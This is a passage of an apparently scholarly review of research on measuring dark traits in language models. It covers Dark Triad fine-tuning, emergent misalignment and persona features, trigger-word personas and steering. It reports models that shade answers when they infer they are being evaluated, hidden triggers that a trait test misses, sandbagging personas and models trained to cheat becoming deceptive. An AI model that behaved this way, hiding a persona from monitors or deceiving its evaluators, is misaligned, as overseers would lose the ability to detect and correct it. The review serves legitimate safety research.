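Impulsivity is the closest trait in this work to the clinical domain of disinhibition. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 requests for advice and put them to 25 models. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human raters would wait, but Grok 4 advised booking at once. Every model rated itself below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, yet in scenarios where people were divided, most models recommended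 the impulsive action more than half the time.

That contrast is less damning than it looks, because the midpoint of a rating scale is not equivalent to a 50% rate of impulsive advice, and advising a stranger to buy a ticket differs from acting rashly as an agent. A more serious problem is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which of them gave the more impulsive advice.

### An instrument written for models

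All these questionnaires are based on human traits, so they may cover the wrong things for models. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, wrote 300 items about what models do, such as hedging, refusing and agreeing with users. The items were 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios. Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers.

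Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras kept the 100 statements that belonged clearly to one factor. Choosing five factors took some judgement, since a standard statistical rule gave 19, but the same factors appeared in both halves of the data. Each factor had an internal consistency (alpha) of at least 0.93.

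To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models judged all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the judges agreed fairly well about how the tested models differed, with an average correlation of 0.51. The tested models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it the most guarded of nine prominent models.

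Human ratings are noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the highest value that the noise allows:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

For verbosity, the observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40 / 0.56 = 0.71. The other correlations stay low, at 0.26 for responsiveness, 0.14 for boldness, and −0.18 for both deference and guardedness. Even verbosity is a doubtful success, because the models' self-described verbosity hardly predicted how many words they wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

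These figures come from the latest version of the paper, which replaced "does not predict" in the title with "gap". Contreras had found a scoring error in the earlier version, which averaged in statements that count against their factor, including 11 of the 29 for responsiveness, without reversing them. The correction moved the average correlation with human ratings from −0.01 to 0.09 and removed an apparent link for guardedness. It also weakened the claim that language-model judges and self-reports share a bias. On responsiveness, self-descriptions still match the judges' ratings (0.53) better than people's (0.18), but Contreras now calls this pattern suggestive, whereas the earlier version treated it as proof.

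The softer title is fair because, with only 25 models, the margin of error on each factor's correlation is around 0.4 either way. Any one factor could have a correlation as strong as the 0.20 found in humans. An average correlation that strong is less plausible, since the interval for the average runs from −0.07 to 0.18.

Deference is the factor closest to sycophancy, which the clinical domain scores miss. Every model rated itself below 2 out of 5 on deference, and these ratings did not track how deferential people judged the models to be. None of the five factors covers deceit or cruelty, so this is only indirect evidence against relying on models' self-reports of antagonism.

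### Job interviews and court assessments

Models may also answer differently when they can infer that they are being evaluated. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites experiments by Salecha and colleagues in which this made models' Big Five answers more socially desirable. Contreras reports that the shift reached 1.2 standard deviations and was larger in more capable models. The finding fits the near-zero symptom scores that ChatGPT and Grok gave when they saw a whole questionnaire at once.

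In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on the Dark Triad scenarios of TRAIT. A score is the percentage of about 1,000 scenarios in which the model picks an answer typical of someone high on the trait. The baseline prompt promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Four others gave the model a reason to look good or bad without telling it how to answer:

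- Good, job: it was applying to work at a psychological treatment centre.
- Good, court: a court was considering whether to relax its custody.
- Bad, job: it was applying to lead a restructuring that would hurt employees.
- Bad, court: after a serious incident, the assessment would help decide between punishment and treatment.

In a further experiment, the job applicant was explicitly instructed to project a "ruthless strategic profile", and the defendant to simulate severe psychological deficits.

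| Trait | Reason to look good | Reason to look bad | Explicit instruction, job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Fell in most models | Rose in most models, mainly for the job | Rose by over 70 points in most models |
| Narcissism | Fell in most models | Rose in most models, mainly for the job | Rose by over 70 points in most models |
| Psychopathy | Fell in all seven for the job; mostly small falls in court, with two rises | Mixed, with many small changes and some falls | Large rises in several models, but uneven |

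Psychopathy scores were close to zero at baseline in most models, so they had little room to fall. The low baseline cannot explain why they rose so unevenly, since a score near zero has the most room to rise. Safety training may keep these scores low. The prompts may also explain the uneven rise, because a restructuring calls for calculation and self-assurance more than thrill-seeking or impulsiveness.

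The researchers also measured whether individual answers moved mostly in one direction. With n₊ scenarios that went from a low-trait to a high-trait answer and n₋ that went the other way, their index simplifies to

Q = (n₊ − n₋) / (n₊ + n₋ + 1)

If 30 answers out of 1,000 rise and 10 fall, Q is 20/41, or about 0.49, but the trait score moves by only 2 percentage points. Q can therefore be large and statistically significant even when the change is too small to matter.

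Explicit instructions also raised scores in the court setting, but by less than in the job setting. The comparison is uneven because the defendant had to look impaired, and the Dark Triad does not measure impairment. GPT-4.1 left 37% to 61% of the questions unanswered under some explicit instructions, particularly in court, yet the answers it did give showed some of the largest increases. As with Claude's refusal to play a therapy client, the result depends on how a researcher treats the missing answers.

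"Faking" is a loose word here because it implies an honest answer to depart from, as a person would have. The baseline is itself a prompt, and a promise of privacy might invite confessions. The ruthless executive could equally count as an induced persona. A monitor would need to hold the test setting constant, along with the question order and the interviewer's manner.

### What validity scales can catch

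Clinicians expect some people to distort their answers, especially when a job or a prison sentence depends on the result. Large inventories include validity scales to detect this, and clinicians read them before the rest of the profile. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) applies the idea to language models and explains that the rest of the profile can't be interpreted if the results on these scales are poor. The standard PID-5 and the SD3 have no such scales.

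Some validity scales look for inconsistent or fixed answers, for example by comparing pairs of similar or opposite statements. These scales carry over best to AI models. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that the MMPI-2's inconsistency scale flagged models whose profiles were untrustworthy, besides the model that answered "true" to nearly everything. Adding such a check to the PID-5 would require new items, since *A head-to-head comparison of eight unique personality systems in predicting somatization phenomenon* lists only 16 of the 220 items as reverse-scored. A model that consistently plays a ruthless executive would still pass the check.

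Other scales detect exaggeration. *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace* describes such scales in one edition of the MMPI, which cover answers that are unusual in the general population and some that are unusual even among psychiatric patients. People who feign illness often claim symptoms that real patients rarely have. Models have no equivalent patient group. Researchers could build one from models with known harmful training, but a model told to act malicious might give the same answers as one trained to be malicious.

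Scales for excessive virtue have a different problem, which is that a language model might agree with their items whether or not it is hiding anything. *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives* gives an example from a psychopathy inventory, "I've never desired to hurt someone". If 10% of honest people and 60% of fakers agreed with a statement like this, agreement would be six times as likely from a faker. A language model might agree 95% of the time in either case, because the statement is arguably true of software, so its agreement would not be evidence of faking. The raised lie scores in the Russian-language study are ambiguous for the same reason.

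*Before You Interpret the Profile* compares training models on human approval to coaching people before a forensic assessment. Such coaching tends to raise scores on the scales for excessive virtue. If the comparison holds, nearly every commercial model has been coached, and a cut-off set on uncoached people would reject most of these models.

A forced-choice test can also make faking harder, because the respondent has to pick between statements that look equally good or equally bad. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) applies a graded version to language models, and Contreras describes earlier attempts as a partial success. In a test for dark traits, a model would have to choose between, say, deceit and cruelty, and some models would probably refuse.

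### Informants, and models that recognise the test

Clinicians also ask someone who knows the patient. The PID-5 has an informant version with statements in the third person, and *Facilitating clinical application of a dimensional model for personality disorders* used a 36-item form of it alongside self-reports. However, in that study's clinical sample, the short form's antagonism scale was so inconsistent that the researchers dropped it.

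A model's informants would be people or other models who read its conversations. They have an advantage over a patient's relatives because they can read thousands of complete transcripts and rate the same ones independently. Contreras's raters already did something similar. Agreement between people and the model judges was highest for guardedness, at 0.63, and poor for deference, so informants might also struggle to rate sycophancy. The model judges' verbosity ratings also followed the length of a reply more closely (0.87) than people's did (0.44).

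A model that recognises a test could defeat many of the validity scales. Published descriptions of these scales are probably in its training data, so it could keep its answers consistent and admit to a few harmless faults. However, a model that recognises a test does not always produce a flattering profile, as the high anxiety scores in the therapy experiments show.

Informant ratings are harder for a model to fake, provided that the transcripts come from ordinary use. A model can also recognise staged scenarios and adjust its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 was franker when told that no outsider was observing it, which suggests that a model's beliefs about its audience can change more than its questionnaire answers. Even in ordinary use, informants can rate only what they see, so a calm and competent deceiver would probably get a low score for deceitfulness.

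## What happens when a model is trained into a dark persona?

Correlations between a model's test scores and its behaviour are hard to interpret because nobody knows beforehand which traits the model has. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a trait into a model and then checking whether its scores and behaviour change accordingly. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this with the Dark Triad in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately make harmful to study it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users want.

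### The human comparison group

Lulla and colleagues first tested 318 people online, 277 of whom completed every task. The participants took the SD3 and a set of other tests, three of which the researchers later gave to models:

- Empathy: a 36-item questionnaire with three scores. Cognitive empathy is the ability to tell what others feel, and affective resonance is sympathy and concern for them. Affective dissonance is pleasure in other people's pain, but the test scores it in reverse, so a low score means more pleasure.
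- Moral dilemmas: participants say whether they would carry out a harmful act. In ten "incongruent" dilemmas, the harm would serve a greater good. In ten "congruent" ones, the harm breaks a moral rule and does not do enough good to justify it, so both common ways of judging the act reject it.
- A sender–receiver task: the participant sends a message to someone who knows less about the payoffs. In three trials, a lie earns the sender more at the receiver's expense. In three others, the truth benefits the receiver at little or no cost to the sender.

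For each dark trait, a regression then selected the measures that helped to predict it. The researchers checked its predictions on people left out of the fitting, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a person's trait score, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average score. Perfect predictions give 1. Predicting the average for everyone gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

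Psychopathy was fairly predictable (R² = 0.54), but only from the empathy questionnaire, age and gender, not the behavioural tasks. Machiavellianism was less predictable (R² = 0.26), and more Machiavellian people endorsed more harm in the incongruent dilemmas. The equation for narcissism linked the trait to more lies and better cognitive empathy, but it predicted new people's scores worse than a plain average would have (R² = −0.09), so these links may be due to chance.

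In Lulla and colleagues' network analysis, which measures how strongly each score is tied to the others, affective resonance scores highest (1.21), followed by psychopathy (1.07) and affective dissonance (1.00). Lulla and colleagues nevertheless call affective dissonance the central deficit connecting the three traits.

### Fifty-six variants

For the second study, the researchers fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The training data came from older questionnaires, with 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. A fourth dataset combined the three, with about 140 items. Each example presented a statement, and the researchers trained the model to respond with the extreme answer that scored highest on the trait. Four "light" datasets paired the same statements with the opposite answers, which made eight variants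 of each model and 56 in all.

Half the answers in each dataset agreed with the statement and half disagreed, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain why the dark and light variants differed.

Each variant took the tests five times, answering only with a number or a yes-or-no choice. The table shows the averages for the original models and the four dark variants. SD3 scores run from 1 to 5.

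| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Harm endorsed, congruent | Harm endorsed, incongruent | Lies out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 |
| Combined | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 |

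Training on only a few dozen questionnaire answers moved every measure in the harmful direction. The combined variants endorsed twice as much congruent harm as the original models. Lying rose less, from about a third of opportunities to about half. The light variants averaged 1.89 across the three SD3 traits, well below the originals.

### Do the variants resemble dark people?

Lulla and colleagues conclude that the variants closely mirror antisocial people. Like the variants, people with dark traits have less sympathy and endorse more harm, but the match is much weaker for individual traits.

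Every dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained for. The original models already scored highest on that trait, so it is fairer to compare how much each score changed. Psychopathy rose most in all four variants, and Machiavellian training raised it more (by 1.70 points) than psychopathic training did (1.42). This difference could be due to chance, because scores varied widely and there were only seven original models. The researchers also had to drop 20 of the 64 psychopathy items for the GPT models to comply with OpenAI's usage policies, which may have weakened the psychopathic training.

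The empathy results also differ from the human ones. In people, psychopathy had the strongest link to pleasure in others' pain, but Machiavellian training had the largest effect on the models. It lowered the affective dissonance score from 4.64 to 2.39, while psychopathic training lowered it only to 2.89.

The dilemmas allow a more precise check. Subtracting one rate from the other shows how much it matters to a respondent that the harm does some good:

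U = harm endorsed in incongruent dilemmas − harm endorsed in congruent dilemmas

U is 49.6 − 22.3 = 27.3 points for the original models, 27.6 for the combined variants and only 17.2 for the Machiavellian ones. Lulla and colleagues describe Machiavellian training as increasing "moral flexibility", which suggests a readiness to do harm when it brings a benefit. These figures instead point to a greater readiness to do harm whether or not it brings a benefit. In people, Machiavellianism was linked to incongruent harm and had almost no link to congruent harm, but Machiavellian training stood out from the other kinds only on congruent harm.

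The trained models resembled people most closely on narcissism. Training for narcissism produced the most lies and the highest cognitive empathy, the two measures associated with narcissism in people. But narcissism is also the trait whose equation, fitted to human data, failed on new participants, so the human pattern that the models resemble may not be real.

The researchers tested the variants with the SD3 because it shares no items with the training questionnaires, and they take the raised scores as evidence of generalisation instead of memorisation. The SD3's wording is new, but it covers the same subject in the same format, statements to agree or disagree with. Delroy Paulhus helped write both the SD3 and the psychopathy questionnaire used in training. The dilemmas and the sender–receiver task are better evidence because they look different from the training questionnaires. However,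 some of the training statements approve of lying or express indifference to suffering, so endorsing a lie in a short scenario is not a large step from them.

The researchers also used a system prompt that described the model as trained to simulate personality profiles and told it to reflect the relevant traits. If this prompt was present during testing, some of the effect is role-play. The variants had also overfitted to short answers, which left them poor at following other instructions, so they provide little evidence of how a dark persona would behave in a long conversation or as an agent.

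A simpler explanation for most of these results is that the training may have taught the models to answer as a generally bad person, with only slight differences between one dark trait and another. In the AMPD's terms, the models would show high antagonism without a distinctive profile of facets.

### Emergent misalignment

Models can also acquire a bad character from data that never mentions personality. In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code with a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful or faulty data.

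*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues tested whether flawed code itself damages a model. They presented the same code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code therefore matters less than what it implies about its author. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but there is no reason to think this of a teacher who shows the flaw to students.

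*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found the effect in many more settings. The researchers had GPT-4o write questions in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked them 44 unrelated questions. A reply counted as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

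Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For instance, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because the obvious errors were often so absurd that they read like jokes.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the fine-tuning was doing more than weakening safety training. In another experiment, they trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and receives a score for each. A grader gave high scores to wrong answers, and o3-mini also became misaligned. A score carries far less information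 than a written example, so the model could not have copied a malicious tone from its training text.

In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. The versions rewarded for wrong answers sometimes referred to another character instead, such as a "bad boy persona", which hints at what had changed.

### OpenAI's misaligned persona feature

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity to see what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. They ran the test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activity increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making the text incoherent.

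OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, shows the passages that most strongly activated one feature. They are quotations from morally dubious characters, including a Nazi war criminal, a scheming villain in fan fiction and a man boasting of a system for seducing women. Steering GPT-4o towards this feature made its answers malicious, and steering the misaligned models away from it made them behave better. Across the advice and code datasets, the feature's activity also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

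These results suggest how fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior more broadly. GPT-4o could already imitate villains before the fine-tuning. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, strengthening the villain persona is an easy way to produce it, and this also brings out the persona's other behaviors.

A clinician would rate these characters high on several facets of antagonism, such as callousness, manipulativeness and grandiosity, so the villain feature seems to represent a type of character instead of one clinical trait. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire, which have no facet in the PID-5. Steering with the villain feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the satire features did produce factual errors.

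The feature was also more sensitive than the test questions. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was incorrect. The feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. This is encouraging for monitoring, but the researchers knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that drew it out, and compared one model before and after a short period of training. People monitoring a model usually lack these advantages.

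The misalignment was easy to reverse. OpenAI reports that training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to zero. Training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, but the resulting model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Later work supports the idea that the bad character exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that fine-tuning on bad data from four unrelated areas used the same small set of directions in the model's activity, and that these directions were already present in the original model. Keeping them out of the model's activity during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced it.

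How badly a model behaves after this training varies with the question and the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied from one test question to another, and that the model's activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads fairly evenly across subjects but less evenly across tasks, and was usually strongest when the test used the same kind of task as the training. A model trained on bad medical advice may therefore give bad financial advice too, yet behave better on tasks that don't involve giving advice. Measuring its antagonism only through requests for advice would overstate how far the change extends.

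### Character as a latent variable

If models learn a character from bad data, data that openly displays the character should teach it more effectively than data that only contains mistakes. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. A latent variable is a hidden quantity that affects many observable answers, and psychologists treat traits such as antagonism the same way.

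Su and colleagues took users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance and generated replies in three characters: evil, sycophantic and hallucinatory (confidently making things up). For comparison, they trained other copies on the incorrect advice from Wang and colleagues. A judge model then rated how strongly each reply showed a trait, from 0 to 100. Instead of recording the judge's single most likely rating, the researchers averaged over all of them:

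trait expression = Σ s·p(s) / Σ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability the judge gives to rating s. If it gives 80 a probability of 0.6 and 30 a probability of 0.4, the result is 60.

Training on the evil character produced far more malice than training on incorrect advice, which had almost no effect on misalignment. The incorrect advice lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while the evil character left them nearly unchanged. A model can therefore become malicious with little loss of capability, so poor performance is an unreliable warning sign.

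The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Replies written to be evil are openly malicious, so it is unsurprising that they teach more malice than mistaken replies do. The near-zero result for incorrect advice is also odd, since Wang and colleagues found strong effects from the same kind of data in GPT-4o and cite a study in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after narrow training. Su and colleagues may have compared their character data with an unusually weak baseline.

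When the researchers trained a model in one subject and tested it in others, the sycophantic and hallucinatory characters carried over more strongly than the evil one. This is awkward for a clinical scheme like the AMPD, which covers sycophancy and hallucination worst.

Su and colleagues also showed that a character can stay hidden until a trigger appears. They trained models on 500 malicious examples that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 harmless ones without it. The trait was strong when the trigger was present and close to its normal level otherwise.

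### Reading about AI during pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that reads about badly behaved AI systems during pretraining, the long first stage of training before fine-tuning, comes to behave like them. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text, then had them choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text in two of the mixtures.

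| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect of the bad ones did not extend to new scenarios. After all the models had the same further training as assistants, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI now also did better than the ordinary one, choosing badly 21% of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

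The researchers also gave their models TRAIT, the scenario test of the Big Five and the Dark Triad. Training on documents about well-behaved AI lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy. But the model trained on little text about AI scored higher on the dark traits than the ordinary model, even though it made fewer bad choices. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI system should answer, which pushed its scores towards those of random guessing. Further training then removed most of the differences in dark traits but left the large difference in bad choices, so the trait scores alone would not have revealed the most durable effect of the pretraining.

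### A persona behind a trigger word

The largest change in dark-trait scores comes from an attempt to make models safer. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried to confine bad behaviour to a context that developers could switch off. They invented a word and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AI systems that behave badly when the word is present and well when it is absent. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the word always in the system prompt.

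Without the word, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had never been given the documents. The bad behaviour returned when the word was present.

The TRAIT scores followed the same pattern, with all three dark traits rising from low to near the maximum when the trigger word was present. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, neuroticism and extraversion rose, and openness barely changed. In clinical domains, these changes correspond roughly to higher antagonism, disinhibition and negative affectivity, and lower detachment.

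These scores may reflect a general tendency to choose bad advice rather than a detailed clinical profile. In TRAIT, the model chooses between pieces of advice, and the researchers had just trained this model to give harmful advice when the trigger word appeared. Consistently choosing the worse option would raise all three dark traits and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness and conscientiousness. Only the rise in extraversion does not obviously fit this explanation. Because all three dark traits were near the maximum, the scores also cannot be used to tell whether the persona was more Machiavellian than psychopathic.

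A trait test under the ordinary prompt would have given this model a reassuring profile. System prompts could also bring out the persona without the trigger word. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was in "sandbox" mode raised misalignment on unrelated questions from 17% to 27%, and "simulation" mode raised it to 33%. The same prompts had made no difference before the model was fine-tuned on dangerous advice.

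## What happens when a dark persona is prompted or steered?

Prompting and activation steering affect a model only while it runs, unlike fine-tuning. Both are quicker to try, and researchers can give one model the same trait with each method and compare the damage.

### Which dark traits a prompt can produce

In 2024, Lee and colleagues prompted four models, all now obsolete, to be high or low on one trait at a time, then gave them the TRAIT scenarios. A score of 100 meant that every answer matched the prompt. Scores averaged 85, from 73 for Llama 2 to 95 for GPT-4. Prompts for Machiavellianism (87) and narcissism (85) worked better than prompts for psychopathy (80).

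Lee and colleagues suspect that psychopathy is the dark trait closest to the harms that safety training targets. But high neuroticism was even harder to produce (72), and low conscientiousness was also hard. Training a model to be a calm, diligent assistant might make any opposite character harder to prompt, whether or not it is dangerous.

Somewhat newer models show little of this resistance on a questionnaire. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 to be extremely disagreeable. Its SD3 psychopathy score rose from 1.33 to 4.56 out of 5, and its Machiavellianism and narcissism scores both reached the maximum. TRAIT tests the advice a model gives, and a model may describe itself as callous more readily than it gives callous advice.

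### Careless and disagreeable personas

Low conscientiousness is the Big Five counterpart of disinhibition, and Fitz and colleagues came closest to testing how disinhibition affects a model. They gave five models system prompts made of adjectives describing one end of a trait, then ran several standard tests. These included TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions; the commonsense morality part of ETHICS; and MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. To test sycophancy, the researchers disputed the model's answers and recorded how often it changed them.

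| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | Commonsense morality | General knowledge | Changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no persona | 83.2% | 71.4% | 84.6% | 9.5% |
| Low conscientiousness | 44.4% | 38.7% | 67.8% | 98.8% |
| Low agreeableness | 80.5% | 41.3% | 83.8% | 1.6% |
| Low on both, high extraversion | 74.2% | 40.6% | 83.7% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no persona | 78.1% | 71.5% | 89.4% | 40.5% |
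| Low conscientiousness | 72.9% | 67.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% |
| Low agreeableness | 75.0% | 39.5% | 87.6% | 13.2% |
| Low on both, high extraversion | 74.4% | 62.1% | 88.6% | 54.9% |

Low conscientiousness lowered GPT-4.1's performance on every test. It hardly affected DeepSeek-V3, except that DeepSeek-V3, like GPT-4.1, gave up its answers more easily. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B lost roughly 20 to 40 points on safety tasks. Fitz and colleagues report the same range for all three models in their main comparison, but the third, Llama-4 Maverick, lost only 12 points on TruthfulQA and 5 on commonsense morality. Across many rewordings of the prompts, the average gap between high and low conscientiousness was about 13 or 14 points on those two tests and 4 on general knowledge.

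GPT-4.1 scored 85% without the prompt, so it still had the knowledge to answer. Playing a careless character is enough to lower the score, because such a character gets exam questions wrong. Fitz and colleagues say this may be a form of sandbagging, or performing below one's ability. The drop on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a disinhibited persona is deceitful.

Low agreeableness, the counterpart of antagonism, had a narrower and more consistent effect. It lowered commonsense morality scores by 20 to 32 points in all five models. General knowledge scores fell by less than 2 points in three of them, so a general knowledge test would have missed the change in those models. On the yes-or-no morality questions, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they were choosing the answers a bad person would give.

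Disagreeable personas also changed their answers less often in all five models, as one would expect if sycophancy is partly excess agreeableness. But highly agreeable personas changed their answers more often in only two of the five.

The combined persona in the table, which Fitz and colleagues designed to resemble the Dark Triad, sometimes performs better than a persona with only one of its traits. DeepSeek-V3 did much better on morality with the combined persona than with low agreeableness alone. GPT-4.1 scored 16 points higher on general knowledge with the combined persona than with low conscientiousness alone, even though it rated its own conscientiousness almost the same under both prompts (1.17 and 1.10). Two personas with nearly the same trait score can therefore perform very differently. This may be because the models portray a whole character, such as a hapless slacker or a charming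 crook, or because a longer list of adjectives dilutes each trait.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted traits through choices in a game instead of answers to exam questions. In each of ten rounds, two players either cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When the researchers set the agreeableness score in the prompt to its minimum, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. The other traits had much smaller effects.

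One opponent played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The possible totals against it show how crude the disagreeable persona was:

- Always defecting: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14
- Always cooperating: 10 × 3 = 30
- Cooperating until the last round, then defecting: 9 × 3 + 5 = 32

The disagreeable persona prompt produced behavior closer to blunt hostility than to cunning. A calculating Machiavellian would choose the third strategy, as GPT-5 often did with no persona. The disagreeable persona earned less than half as many points.

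### Steering with dark features

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama-3.3-70B with features from a sparse autoencoder. In the first of two methods for choosing features, the model responded to 140 items from Dark Triad questionnaires, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. The researchers looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two sets of answers. The top three dark features were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

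For the second method, Berg and Lulla searched the feature labels for words related to the traits and found three different features, labelled as threats, narcissism and Machiavellian concepts. A language model writes such labels based on the text that activates a feature, so a label may describe what the feature responds to but not what it does when amplified.

The contrast method's results depended somewhat on the text used. The method found no useful signal when the model only agreed or disagreed with each item, so the researchers had to ask for two or three sentences. When they repeated the search with 15 hand-written scenarios, the manipulation feature came first again, but only two of the top five dark features were the same.

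The steered model took the SD3 and the empathy, dilemma and sender–receiver tests from the fine-tuning study by Lulla and colleagues. It also answered 12 new vignettes, including one about whether to claim credit for a team's work, on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers meant darker choices.

| Condition | Vignettes (1–5) | SD3 (1–5) | Harm endorsed, congruent | Harm endorsed, incongruent |
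|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrast features, half strength | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% | 40% |
| Contrast features, full strength | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrast features, reversed | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| Label features, full strength | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
| Dark persona by prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

Berg and Lulla treat the vignettes as a measure of behaviour. They conclude that contrast features change both what a model reports about itself and what it does, while label features change only the report. If so, anyone who chooses features to steer or monitor by name could choose the wrong ones. However, the vignettes are also a kind of self-report. The model was told in the system prompt that it was taking a personality questionnaire, and a single-digit answer is closer to a stated intention than to an action.

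The dilemma results also conflict with this conclusion. Steering with the label features more than doubled the rate at which the model endorsed harm, about as much as steering with the contrast features did. Reversing the contrast features should have made the model kinder, but it doubled the rate in congruent dilemmas, where the harm does too little good to justify it. The reversal lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores on the SD3 but raised narcissism, which had also risen when the researchers steered towards the dark traits.

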